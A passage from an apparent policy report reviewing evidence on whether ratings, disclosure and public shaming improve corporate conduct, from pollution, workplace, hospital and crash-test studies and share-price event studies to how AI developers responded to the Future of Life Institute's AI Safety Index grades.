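This is the most direct evidence that a bad rating works better alongside some other pressure, but it is fragile. Only about 8% of the yearly observations came from companies with a poor rating, and Sharkey and Bromley divided that group further by competition and by regulation. The effects are also suspiciously large. If one percentage point lowers emissions by 6.6%, ten points would cut them by about half. Sharkey and Bromley call the differences between industries preliminary, since companies weren't randomly assigned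 to them.

The study also examined whether companies were gaming the ratings by improving their scores without polluting less. If so, ratings should have risen while emissions stayed the same. Instead, emissions fell between 2001 and 2004, and the proportion of rated companies with a good rating dropped from 11.5% to 4.7%. These figures are less conclusive than they seem, because KLD was adding smaller companies during those years and most of its ratings were neutral.

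Many of the available improvements were mundane changes that cost little and reduced pollution directly. One chemicals company had its shift supervisors walk round every four hours looking for leaks. An electrical firm reduced its copper emissions by cutting wire more precisely.

### A good rating that made companies less generous

A favourable rating can have the opposite effect from the one the rater wants. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos of Brigham Young University studied KLD's first ratings of corporate charity, from the early 1990s, and summarised their results in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022; ESG stands for environmental, social and governance). KLD rated a company as generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pretax profits to charity. A founder of the ratings hoped that companies not rated as generous would then give more.

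The badly rated companies didn't respond. Those rated as generous cut their giving by about 25%, from a little over 2% of profits to about 1.5%. Lewis and Carlos suspect that the praise embarrassed managers, since investors at the time expected them to maximise profits and might see a reputation for charity as a sign of waste. Analysts and large investors did later penalise companies with favourable ratings.

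Managers may also have learned from KLD that 1.5% counted as generous and seen no reason to give more. The average fell almost exactly to that threshold, which is consistent with this explanation, though the paper favors a different one. It also argues that the companies weren't returning to normal after a few unusually generous years, because the gap between the two groups had existed long before the ratings.

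Either explanation could apply to AI safety, though it is very different from charity in the 1990s. An AI developer that learns it is comfortably ahead of its competitors might relax. If an important customer dislikes safety restrictions, a high safety grade could even be a liability.

### What happened when a rater stopped rewarding silence

Kiesel and Schnitzler (2024), in *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?*, studied a change in how the data company Refinitiv scored companies. Until April 2020, Refinitiv gave companies half marks for any item on which they published no information. It then began giving no marks for missing information, and also applied the change to past scores. About 86% of companies lost points. The average loss was 7.8 on a scale of 100, and some companies lost as much as 25.

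The sample covered 6,149 companies around the world from 2018 to 2023. Those that lost the most points improved their scores the most afterwards, and their scores from a competing agency, S&P Global, rose as well. The improvement came largely from disclosure. Among companies that had lost more than ten points, the share publishing a sustainability report rose from 40% to over 80% in two years, and the share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60%. They also became more likely to answer S&P Global's surveys, but there was no similar rise in how many joined the UN Global Compact, a set of public commitments on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption.

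However, the companies that later reduced their carbon emissions relative to their size were those that gained from the new method, not those that lost points. The companies that gained tended to be heavy emitters that already reported in detail. Penalizing companies for not disclosing therefore seems to have led them to publish reports and set up committees but not to run cleaner operations, at least in the first few years.

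The companies that lost points had already begun to disclose more before Refinitiv changed its method, so Kiesel and Schnitzler do not claim that the new method caused the improvement. Investors were also asking all companies for sustainability reports in those years. The results still fit the prediction that scores rise fastest on the items that are cheapest to improve. The paper cites other researchers' interviews with 18 Italian firms, in which companies also said that they had mainly improved their disclosure.

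### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studies workplace safety, whereas the studies above measure pollution, charity and paperwork. It uses press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that inspects workplaces. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release about any workplace whose fines reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

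A workplace fined $41,000 was probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but much more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Comparing what happened after fines just above and below the cutoff therefore isolates the effect of publicity. OSHA never announced the cutoff, so employers could not negotiate their fines down to stay below it.

The main estimate in Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* is that an OSHA press release about a fine at one workplace reduced violations at others in the same sector within five kilometres by about 73% over the next three years. OSHA's regional offices were supposed to issue a press release when a fine exceeded a cutoff. When the original fine was just above the cutoff, inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at the neighbouring workplaces than when it was just below. But the offices did not follow the rule strictly, and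 crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection for each press release, compared with an average of 2.36 without one.

Several checks support the result. Johnson found no drop at other, meaningless cutoffs, or at $40,000 before 2009 in regions that were not yet using that figure. He also found no drop among nearby workplaces in other sectors, whose managers had less reason to notice the news.

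Injuries seem to have fallen too. OSHA inspects after any accident that kills a worker or puts three or more in hospital, and in the draft, crossing the cutoff led to 0.13 fewer of these inspections nearby, a drop of 47%. This estimate must be too high, at least for typical neighbourhoods. If only a quarter of the cases involved an extra press release, each release would have had to prevent about 0.5 accidents, when the average number of accidents was below 0.3. Because the accidents are rare and the result is barely statistically significant, it is better evidence that injuries fell than of how much.

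The comparison with inspections is similarly uncertain. The draft's conservative estimate was that OSHA would need at least 40 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The figure in the published article was 210.

Johnson's best explanation is that employers responded because they feared their workers would demand safer conditions. A press release gives workers a reason to do so, which matters most where they have bargaining power. According to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, workplaces improved considerably in areas with strong unions but did not improve in areas with weak ones.

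The study provides much less evidence about the workplaces that OSHA named. Few of them were inspected again, and construction sites, a large part of OSHA's work, are hard to track because contractors move on. In the draft, Johnson found signs of improvement but called them suggestive. Johnson also notes that, in theory, a shamed company might not improve because it gains little from becoming safer if it can't convince anyone that it has done so. An AI company whose grader cannot verify its claims may be in this position.

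### Mine safety records in financial reports

American mines already had public safety records when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, in July 2010. The Act required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, mostly companies with publicly traded shares, to include these records in their financial reports as well. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares these companies' mines with mines whose owners were exempt. Because the records were already public, the comparison measures the effect of presenting them to investors.

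The 2016 working paper *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* found that safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while labour productivity declined. Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that there were 151 registered owners and that citations were counted per hour of inspection, so the drop in citations does not simply mean that inspectors visited less.

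The lost productivity suggests that the disclosure rule led companies to make real improvements. A mine would produce less per worker if it stopped work to repair a roof, but would have no reason to if it only tidied up its paperwork.

The main weakness is that the Act came three months after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, which killed 29 miners in April 2010. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, was a listed company. Regulators, journalists and investors may have put more pressure on other large listed companies than on small private ones, in which case some of the improvement would have happened without the reporting rule.

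### Restaurant grades and a disputed result

For years, the best-known example of a successful safety grade was the hygiene card in Los Angeles restaurant windows. From January 1998, Los Angeles County inspectors issued cards showing an A for a hygiene score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the cards, while others made it voluntary. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that diners paid more attention to hygiene when choosing where to eat. They also compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and estimated that the cards had reduced admissions by 20%.

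The fall in admissions is important because higher scores alone are weak evidence that restaurants improved. Inspectors know which restaurants are about to miss an A, and a sympathetic inspector can turn an 89 into a 90.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data and found that the result did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards appeared, so admissions in Los Angeles were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. The researchers found the same apparent improvement when they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their restaurant grading.

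The evidence that inspection scores rose and diners changed their behaviour does not depend on the hospital data, so restaurants may well have become cleaner. But the claim that grading kept people out of hospital has lost most of its support. Other ratings could be misjudged in the same way, because many are introduced after a scandal or an accident. Conditions tend to improve after an unusually bad period, and a rating introduced then can be credited with improvement it did not cause.

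### How surgeons improved their results by choosing patients

A hospital can lower its death rate by operating better or by avoiding the patients most likely to die. New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s, and Pennsylvania soon did the same. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill each patient was so that surgeons would not look worse for taking difficult cases.

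The adjustment could use only what was in the records. Suppose two patients have the same recorded conditions, so the formula gives each a 4% risk of dying. The surgeon can see that one is frail, with a true risk of 7%, and the other is robust, with a risk of 1%. A surgeon who operates only on robust patients like the second will have a death rate about a quarter of the predicted rate, without any improvement in skill.

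In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested whether this happened. They used records of elderly patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to compare the two states with the rest of the country before and after the report cards. Surgeons choose whom to operate on, so a study of bypass patients alone would have missed the problem. The researchers therefore also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery.

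They found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients. One benefit was that very ill patients became more likely to go to hospitals suited to treating them. But overall spending rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest patients. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

By contrast, Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* that the risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Some of that fall may reflect better surgery, and the study by Dranove, Kessler and colleagues covers only elderly patients in the first few years of the scheme. Still, a rater that looked only at this death rate would have judged the programme a great success.

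AI developers can similarly choose what gets measured. For example, a company might submit its most cautious product to outside testers, or decide that a new model is too small a change to need a full safety report.

### How carmakers strengthened the side that was tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, introduced a crash test in 2012 in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front end hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. This imitates clipping a tree or the corner of another vehicle, a type of crash that bypassed the main protective structures of many cars. The Institute tested only the driver's side because many cars on the road carry no front passenger.

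Carmakers responded quickly. By 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models, and about three-quarters of those models then earned the top rating of "good". The Institute crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating on that side. Three would have been rated "acceptable", two "marginal" and one, the Toyota RAV4, "poor".

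This is what the multitask model predicts when one task counts towards the score and a similar one does not. It is a mild form of gaming, because the driver's side became safer and nothing suggests that the passenger's side became more dangerous. But a buyer who thought "good" described the whole car would have been wrong.

The Institute also found that it could not reliably spot the difference by visual inspection instead of another crash test. The extra reinforcement on the driver's side was visible on the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue, but other models looked the same on both sides and still did worse on the passenger's side.

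The Institute then began to rate the passenger's side as well. In the first round, in October 2017, 10 of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating. From 2018, a car needed at least an acceptable passenger-side rating to win the Institute's highest award, which carmakers use in their advertising. Toyota's redesigned 2019 RAV4 earned a good rating on both sides.

So the change worked for the front passenger, although the 2016 results were for SUVs and the 2017 results were for midsize cars, so they are not directly comparable. The same problem then appeared in the back seat. Carmakers had spent years improving seat belts and airbags in the front, where the dummies sat. When the Institute added a rear-seat dummy to an older frontal test in 2022, only 2 of the 15 small SUVs it tested earned a good rating.

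The Institute has found that a driver in a car rated good in that older test is 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in a car rated poor, so carmakers that designed for the test still saved lives.

### When ratings improved safety, and whether AI developers are in the same position

Ratings seem to have worked best when someone with power over the company cared about the result. In the pollution studies this meant regulators, competitors and investors, and in the OSHA study, organised workers. American AI developers have strong competitors, and many business customers can easily switch to another model. But the developers face no federal inspectors comparable to OSHA's, and it is unclear how many customers would switch over a safety grade. Few AI researchers belong to a union, though experienced ones are hard to replace and may have more bargaining power than most unionised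 workers. They can use that power only if they know about the problem and feel free to speak, and agreements like Meta's ban on disparagement discourage them from speaking.

Ratings also need to be tied to an outcome that a company can't easily improve through paperwork alone, such as injuries, regulatory fines or crash results. AI has few equivalents. Graders could count security breaches or test how often a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, and progress on these measures would be evidence of better safety. Catastrophes are too rare to count in the same way.

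The poorly rated polluters that improved were mostly those that still had cheap improvements to make. AI companies with low grades probably have easy improvements to make too, such as giving outside testers more time before a release. But many of their easiest steps involve only writing documents, and Refinitiv's experience suggests that companies will take those first. A grader can counter this by giving little credit for a policy until there is evidence that the company follows it.

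Another lesson from crash testing is that the rater should be able to run its own tests and change them. The Institute buys its cars from ordinary dealers, so a carmaker cannot send it a specially strengthened one. AI graders can similarly test the public version of a product, and can vary the questions so that a developer cannot train its model to pass. But some of the most serious risks come from models that a company uses internally before release. Outsiders cannot buy access to those, so they must rely on what the company chooses to show them.

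The effects on unnamed companies are harder to apply to AI developers. In Johnson's study, OSHA's press releases mainly affected workplaces near the one named, and there are far fewer leading AI developers than factories or building sites. Almost all of them already have grades, so the companies still without one are smaller and may not expect anyone to rate them. In Sharkey and Bromley's study, unrated companies responded only under heavy regulation.

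Researchers also can't yet repeat the KLD study on AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies that its staff picked, so there is no similar group of unrated companies to compare them with. If the Institute extended its index to several dozen smaller developers, chosen by a fixed rule such as revenue, researchers could use the companies just below the cutoff as the comparison group.

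## Share-price studies: how much being named costs

The studies of KLD's ratings found that poorly rated companies cut their pollution, but they did not measure how much money a bad rating costs. The change in a publicly traded company's share price gives a quick estimate. Investors who expect a rating or a government order to reduce future profits will pay less for the shares, and the size of the fall shows how much value they think the company has lost.

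### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to any one company. An event study therefore compares how a company's share price moved after an announcement with an estimate of how it would have moved without the announcement.

Researchers start with an estimation window, a period before the announcement in which they measure how closely the company's shares followed the market. The simplest version fits a straight line:

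expected return = a + b × market return

A return is the percentage change in price over a day. Here a is the share's typical return on a day when the market doesn't move, and b is how much the share tends to move for each 1% move in the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

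Suppose a government puts a company on a restricted list on a Tuesday. Over the previous 100 trading days, its shares moved 1.5% for each 1% move in the market, with no additional drift, so a is 0 and b is 1.5.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | -1% | -1.5% | -4.5% | -3% |
| Wednesday | +1% | +1.5% | +2.5% | +1% |

The market's movement accounts for 1.5 percentage points of Tuesday's fall, and the listing accounts for the other 3. If the company was worth $20 billion on Monday evening, the listing cost its shareholders about $600 million on the first day. Shareholders recovered some of that on Wednesday, leaving a cumulative abnormal return of -2%.

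The researchers must also check that the result isn't ordinary noise. A fall of 3% is unlikely to be chance if abnormal returns in the estimation window rarely went beyond 1% in either direction, but it is weak evidence if they often reached 3%. Averaging over many companies removes some noise, but it helps less when one announcement affects all of them on the same day, because their shares then tend to move together.

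Finding the day investors learned the news is also difficult. The Pentagon released its latest 1260H list on June 8, 2026, but the official notice from the Department of Defense (2026) is dated June 10. A study that began on June 10 would miss most of the reaction.

### The first publication of pollution figures

The best-known share-price studies of public disclosure concern the Toxics Release Inventory, an American register to which factories have had to report their toxic releases since 1987. The Environmental Protection Agency first published the figures in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the register had negative abnormal returns that day and lost an average of $4.1 million in share value. Journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution.

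The loss was probably small for most large companies, since $4.1 million is 0.41% of the value of a $1 billion company. Nobody had ordered these companies to do anything, so the fall is evidence that investors can react to disclosure alone. Investors may have worried about customers and neighbours, or about future lawsuits and clean-up costs.

By comparison, *News Media as a Channel of Environmental Information Disclosure* reports an average fall of 1.2% in market value after negative environmental news. Massier and Römer (2012) found that publishing a European emissions register lowered the share prices of the German companies in it. Investors did not seem to penalise carbon dioxide emissions, but the size of the fall depended on a company's other emissions.

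A fall in the share price does not show that managers will change anything, so Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, looked at what companies did next. Those whose shares fell most on the day the pollution figures came out later cut their emissions more than other companies in their industries.

This result links financial harm to changed conduct, as the decision model predicts. Managers plausibly care about the share price because a lower price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares and reduces the wealth of executives who own shares.

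But the share-price fall may not have caused the cuts. Suppose a chemical company's figures are much worse than expected. Its shares fall, but the same figures also attract a reporter, a regulator and angry neighbours. The company might then reduce its emissions because of the neighbours rather than the share price. It may also have cheaper improvements available than its cleaner competitors, as KLD's poorly rated polluters did. Comparing companies within an industry removes the effect of industry-wide changes, but not these differences between companies.

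Another question is whether disclosure caused the wider decline in toxic releases. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a Census Bureau working paper on oil refineries, describes the view that it did as a common belief and notes that earlier research consisted mainly of event studies. The paper tests this belief directly, using data on individual plants.

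### A ban on dealing with Tencent's main product

Government restrictions can cause much larger falls. On August 6, 2020, President Trump issued executive orders that would, after 45 days, bar anyone under American jurisdiction from transactions with TikTok or WeChat, the messaging and payment app owned by Tencent. The orders are therefore evidence about the effect of a binding ban rather than a label.

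Investors had heard rumours about TikTok, but the order against WeChat was a surprise. In the week before, American newspapers mentioned TikTok or its owner, ByteDance, in connection with sanctions about three times as often as WeChat or its owner, Tencent. ByteDance has no publicly traded shares, so researchers could measure the direct effect only on Tencent.

Crippa, Kalyanpur and Newman (2025), in *Financial Sanction Spillovers and Firm Interdependence*, used an estimation window from 30 to 3 trading days before the order. They compared each share with the individual S&P 500 companies whose shares had best predicted its movements, rather than with a market index. They studied Tencent and three overlapping groups of companies whose shares traded in the United States.

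| Group | Companies | Abnormal return on the first day | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 1 | -8.36 points | Not applicable (p = 0.009) |
| Companies that relied on WeChat for revenue | 38 | -3.28 points | -4.78 to -1.78 |
| Companies in which Tencent owned shares | 29 | -2.65 points | -4.13 to -1.17 |
| Chinese companies | 208 | -1.98 points | -3.00 to -0.97 |

The losses grew over the following week, reaching 6.56 points for companies that relied on WeChat and 4.35 points for those partly owned by Tencent. Crippa and colleagues also report losses more than a year later, but they acknowledge that event studies are poorly suited to measuring long-term effects. Over a year, too many other events can affect a company's share price.

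Officials had not named a retailer that sells through WeChat or accused it of anything, so its shares probably fell because investors expected disruption to its business. Shares in other Chinese companies that no official had named may have fallen because investors feared those companies would be next.

An earlier draft, *Estimating the Boundaries of Economic Coercion in the US-China Relationship* (Kalyanpur, Newman and Zhang, 2021), instead found no statistically significant effect on other Chinese companies. Its estimate for 168 of them, -3% on the first day, was nevertheless larger than the later version's. The two versions used different samples, benchmarks and statistical tests. Effects of 2 or 3 points on a single day are clearly sensitive to such choices, but both versions found that Tencent lost about 8% on the first day.

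The 2021 abstract also reports that directly targeted companies did more than 20% worse than expected. This is misleading because the figure averages Tencent with Fastly, an American cloud company that neither order named. Fastly earned about 12% of its revenue from TikTok, and its abnormal return on the first day was -34%. Losing 12% of revenue would not normally cut a company's value by a third, so investors were probably also reconsidering Fastly's growth or reacting to other news.

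### Export controls and the Entity List

The Entity List restricts what a company can buy, so it also affects the company's suppliers. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, identified 670 Chinese entities on the list, only 46 of which traded on mainland Chinese exchanges. They also identified 160 publicly traded American suppliers and 126 Chinese ones.

The event window ran from 10 days before each announcement to 10 days after it, and the estimation window ran from 120 to 20 days before it. The announcement dates came from news reports. American suppliers had a cumulative abnormal return of -2.93%, while Chinese suppliers gained 3.48%. Investors apparently expected the listed companies to replace American parts with Chinese ones.

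These figures do not measure the listed companies' own losses, but company accounts give some indication of them. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that being added to the Entity List significantly reduced companies' revenue, employment and assets. The evidence on share prices is weaker. An undergraduate thesis, *Impact of the US-China Trade War to Chinese-Listed Companies' Stock Returns*, found no significant effect on listed companies' returns, but a small sample of volatile shares could easily hide one.

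A company's share price can also hold up when its business suffers. Li reports in *Sanctioned Chinese companies, shunned by foreign funds, are top picks and winners* that some of China's best-performing shares in 2023 belonged to companies under American sanctions. Chinese funds bought them as foreign funds stayed away, and one analyst expected "patriotic buying" to limit the shares' losses. Investors may also have expected sanctioned companies to win more business in China.

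### The Pentagon's label, with and without an investment ban

The Pentagon began naming Chinese military companies in 2020, under an older law than the one behind the 1260H list. It named 20 in June and 11 more in August. On November 12, President Trump banned Americans from trading in these companies' securities starting January 11, 2021, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Issues Executive Order Prohibiting Investments that Finance Communist Chinese Military* (2020).

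Given this sequence, abnormal returns in June and August would show the effect of being named, and those in November would show the added effect of the ban. Nobody appears to have published such a study of the 2020 ban, or an event study of the 1260H list that followed, so the available evidence is raw price moves. Fortune (2020) reported that shares in China Mobile and China Telecom fell sharply after the November order.

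An investment ban can also lower a share price without harming the company's business. Zhang (2020) reported in the South China Morning Post that the order covered at least 20 publicly traded companies worth $440 billion in total, and that American investors had ten months from January 2021 to sell their shares. American funds had to sell even if they expected the companies to prosper. Some of the fall in November may therefore reflect expected selling by these funds, and that part of the fall could reverse once other investors bought the shares.

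The 1260H list does not ban investment, but shares in CATL, a Chinese battery maker, fell 6.1% after the Pentagon added it in January 2025, according to Kharon's *Tencent CATL Among 70 Firms Hit by DOD Chinese Military Company Designation*. The Pentagon added Tencent in the same update, and shares in Prosus, the Dutch investment firm that is Tencent's largest shareholder, fell 7.3%. These falls are close in size to Tencent's abnormal return after the binding order of 2020, but they may include general market movements.

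Lost Pentagon contracts can hardly explain falls of this size. Even the ban on direct contracts that began in June 2026 may have little immediate effect, given the kind of companies on the list, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms to 1260H* (2026). Investors were more likely worried about lost trust or further restrictions. In 2020 they had seen a label lead to an investment ban within five months.

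A fall in share price can reflect both fear of a later ban and expected losses of trust and contracts, and the price alone doesn't show which mattered more. Suppose a company's shares fall 4% after a listing, and investors see a 10% chance of a later ban that would reduce its value by 30%. The expected ban explains 3 percentage points of the fall, leaving 1 for lost trust and contracts. If investors see only a 5% chance, the ban explains 1.5 points and leaves 2.5. The company's best response may depend on which worry is greater. If it fears a ban, it needs to get off the list, by suing or lobbying if necessary, but if it is losing trust, it may do better to reassure its customers.

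The falls on June 8, 2026, were much smaller. O'Keeffe reported that Alibaba's American-traded shares were down 1%, Baidu's 2.1% and BYD's 0.7%. These are also raw price moves, and Alibaba's is from 20 minutes before the market closed. Alibaba's abnormal return would be about zero if similar Chinese shares also fell 1% that day, and about -2% if they rose 1%.

Investors had also seen Alibaba, Baidu and BYD on the withdrawn February list. In May, Bloomberg reported that officials had objected to the absence of two chipmakers, which suggested that the three companies would be listed again.

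An event study measures only the effect of news that surprises investors. Suppose listing Alibaba reduces its value by 5%, but investors already think a listing is 80% likely. The shares will have fallen by 4 points before the announcement and will fall by only about 1 more on the day. The small falls in June therefore do not show that the label was harmless. A proper study would also need to measure abnormal returns after the February posting and after its withdrawal, which may have raised the share price.

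The June list also gave investors new reason to fear later restrictions. A House committee on China called for American exchanges to delist the companies it named, according to NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese*. Any fall in their share prices that day could partly reflect this demand rather than the Pentagon's accusation.

### Applying the method to AI safety grades

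An event study of AI safety grades would leave out some of the most important companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when the Future of Life Institute published its July 2026 grades. Outsiders usually learn a private company's value only when it raises money, and by then many other things have changed. For example, Anthropic's high valuation after the Pentagon excluded it also reflects how fast its business was growing.

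Other graded developers belong to much larger groups. Suppose an AI division makes up a tenth of a group's value, and a poor safety grade reduces the division's value by 5%. The group's shares would fall by 0.5%. If they often move by 1.5% in a day for unrelated reasons, nobody could distinguish that fall from ordinary movement. Averaging across companies would not help much, because the index covers few of them and grades them all on the same day.

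Investors may also learn less from a safety grade than they did from the first Toxics Release Inventory, which gave them pollution figures they had not seen. The Institute's reviewers rely largely on public documents, and a company with a poor grade in one edition will often get another in the next. An investor who already expects an F has no reason to sell when the company gets one. A flat share price after a bad grade would therefore be weak evidence that investors don't care about safety.

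Revenue and customer records would be more useful than share prices, since private companies have them too. A researcher could check whether business customers who knew about a low grade were more likely to switch suppliers than similar customers who didn't. AI companies seldom publish these records, so outsiders have better evidence of how the companies behave after a low grade than of what the grade costs them.

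## AI companies' record across successive safety rankings

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its AI Safety Index in December 2024 and the fourth and latest in July 2026. Six companies appear in all four editions, so outsiders can compare what the companies did after each grade. "Yes" in the table means the company answered the Institute's survey.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
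|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13), no | C+ (2.64), no | C+ (2.67), yes | C+ (2.66), yes |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32), no | C (2.10), yes | C+ (2.31), yes | C (2.28), yes |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55), no | C- (1.76), no | C (2.08), yes | C (2.01), yes |
| Meta | F (0.65), no | D (1.06), no | D (1.10), no | D+ (1.32), yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11), yes | F (0.62), yes | D (1.12), yes | D- (0.88), yes |
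| xAI | D- (0.75), yes | D (1.23), yes | D (1.17), yes | F (0.65), no |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0.37), no | D (1.02), no | F (0.47), no |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- (0.98), no | D- (0.87), no |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F (0.33), no |

The average score of the six long-standing companies rose from 1.25 to 1.57, then to 1.74, and then fell to 1.63. Overall, it moved from a high D to a D+ on the American grading scale.

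### Why a higher grade is weak evidence of safer conduct

Most of that rise came between the first and second editions, when the Future of Life Institute also changed its method the most. Its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) used 42 indicators and an 85-question survey, while its *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) used 33 indicators and 34 questions. Two of the seven reviewers also dropped out, and one joined.

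Anthropic's grade for transparency and communication was a D+ in the first edition. Seven months later it got an A- in the equivalent domain, information sharing, which accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in its overall score. But the Institute had largely replaced the criteria in that domain. In 2024 reviewers looked at lobbying, testimony to lawmakers and Anthropic's score in Stanford's transparency index. In 2025 the Institute moved lobbying to another domain, and reviewers looked at whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and a description of how the model should behave. Because the criteria changed so much, comparing the two grades can't show whether Anthropic became more open in those seven months.

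Z.ai and DeepSeek, the two Chinese companies in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, both failed. By December 2025, Z.ai's score had nearly doubled and DeepSeek's had nearly tripled. The Institute had conceded in the July edition that its method was "rather Western-centric". *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) provided background on Chinese regulation, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, had joined the grading panel. The companies had also done a little. Z.ai let outside testers publish their results without censorship, and DeepSeek helped to write standards for severe risks. But DeepSeek still hadn't published a safety framework or answered the survey, so much of its rise probably came from changes in the grading.

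The last two editions are easier to compare because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) kept all 35 indicators from the previous one and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Of the eight companies in both editions, seven scored lower and Meta scored higher. Some of the drops were trivial, such as the 0.03 points that took OpenAI from a C+ to a C.

The larger losses are not easy to explain either. DeepSeek and Z.ai each fell from a D to an F in governance, though the Future of Life Institute reports no whistleblowing or retaliation scandal at either company. Its reviewers disagreed about how to grade a company that discloses almost nothing. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. Two reviewers had left the panel since December and one had joined, which could have changed the balance between these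 views. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

News also affects the grades. OpenAI's grade for current harms fell from a B in July 2025 to a C- in December. In the Institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) attributes much of the drop to incidents involving ChatGPT, including the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, whose family sued OpenAI. OpenAI's products may have been just as risky in July, before most people knew about the cases.

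### Where the scores rose

The grades are more informative when broken down by domain. The next table shows average grades for the six long-standing companies, with letter grades converted into points.

| Domain | December 2024 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | 0.45 | 1.73 | +1.28 |
| Information sharing | 1.17 | 2.00 | +0.83 |
| Governance | 1.10 | 1.33 | +0.23 |
| Existential safety | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
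| Risk assessment | 1.48 | 1.48 | 0.00 |
| Current harms | 1.60 | 1.52 | -0.08 |

About 90% of the improvement came from safety frameworks and information sharing, the two domains where companies can gain most by publishing documents. Grades for model testing and product harms barely changed. This pattern is what the theory of gaming predicts, and it resembles how companies rated by Refinitiv responded when they began to lose marks for missing information.

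This pattern doesn't prove that anyone gamed the index. Reviewers may have raised their standards for testing as the models became more dangerous, in which case a flat grade could hide real progress. Some of the rise in the information-sharing domain also comes from changes to what it covers. But if a low grade were pushing companies into expensive safety work, that work should appear in the risk assessment domain.

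### Safety frameworks

In December 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a safety framework. Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI had not, and all three got an F on safety frameworks. Meta and xAI released theirs in February 2025, though xAI's was a draft.

A deadline explains the timing of the companies' frameworks better than the grades do. All six companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, which the Institute has never graded, had made the same promise and published its framework in the same month.

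Zhipu AI did not publish a safety framework, despite having promised one and received an F. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) reminded the company of its promise, but a year later the company, by then renamed, still had no published framework. DeepSeek had not published one either, although two editions of the index had called for it.

Later improvements coincide with new laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models call for something similar. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated a framework, and it connects the fuller frameworks of 2026 with approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe. The ranking may have affected what these companies wrote,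 but the laws would have required them to publish something anyway.

### Whistleblowing policies

Whistleblowing policies provide a better test, because the Future of Life Institute asked several companies for the same thing at once. In July 2025, only OpenAI had published its policy, which it did after journalists revealed that it had been binding departing staff to severe non-disparagement clauses. The Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs too.

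By December 2025, Anthropic had described its policy in the survey and promised to publish it soon, and by July 2026 it had published it. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details or published related documents, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. xAI had published nothing similar.

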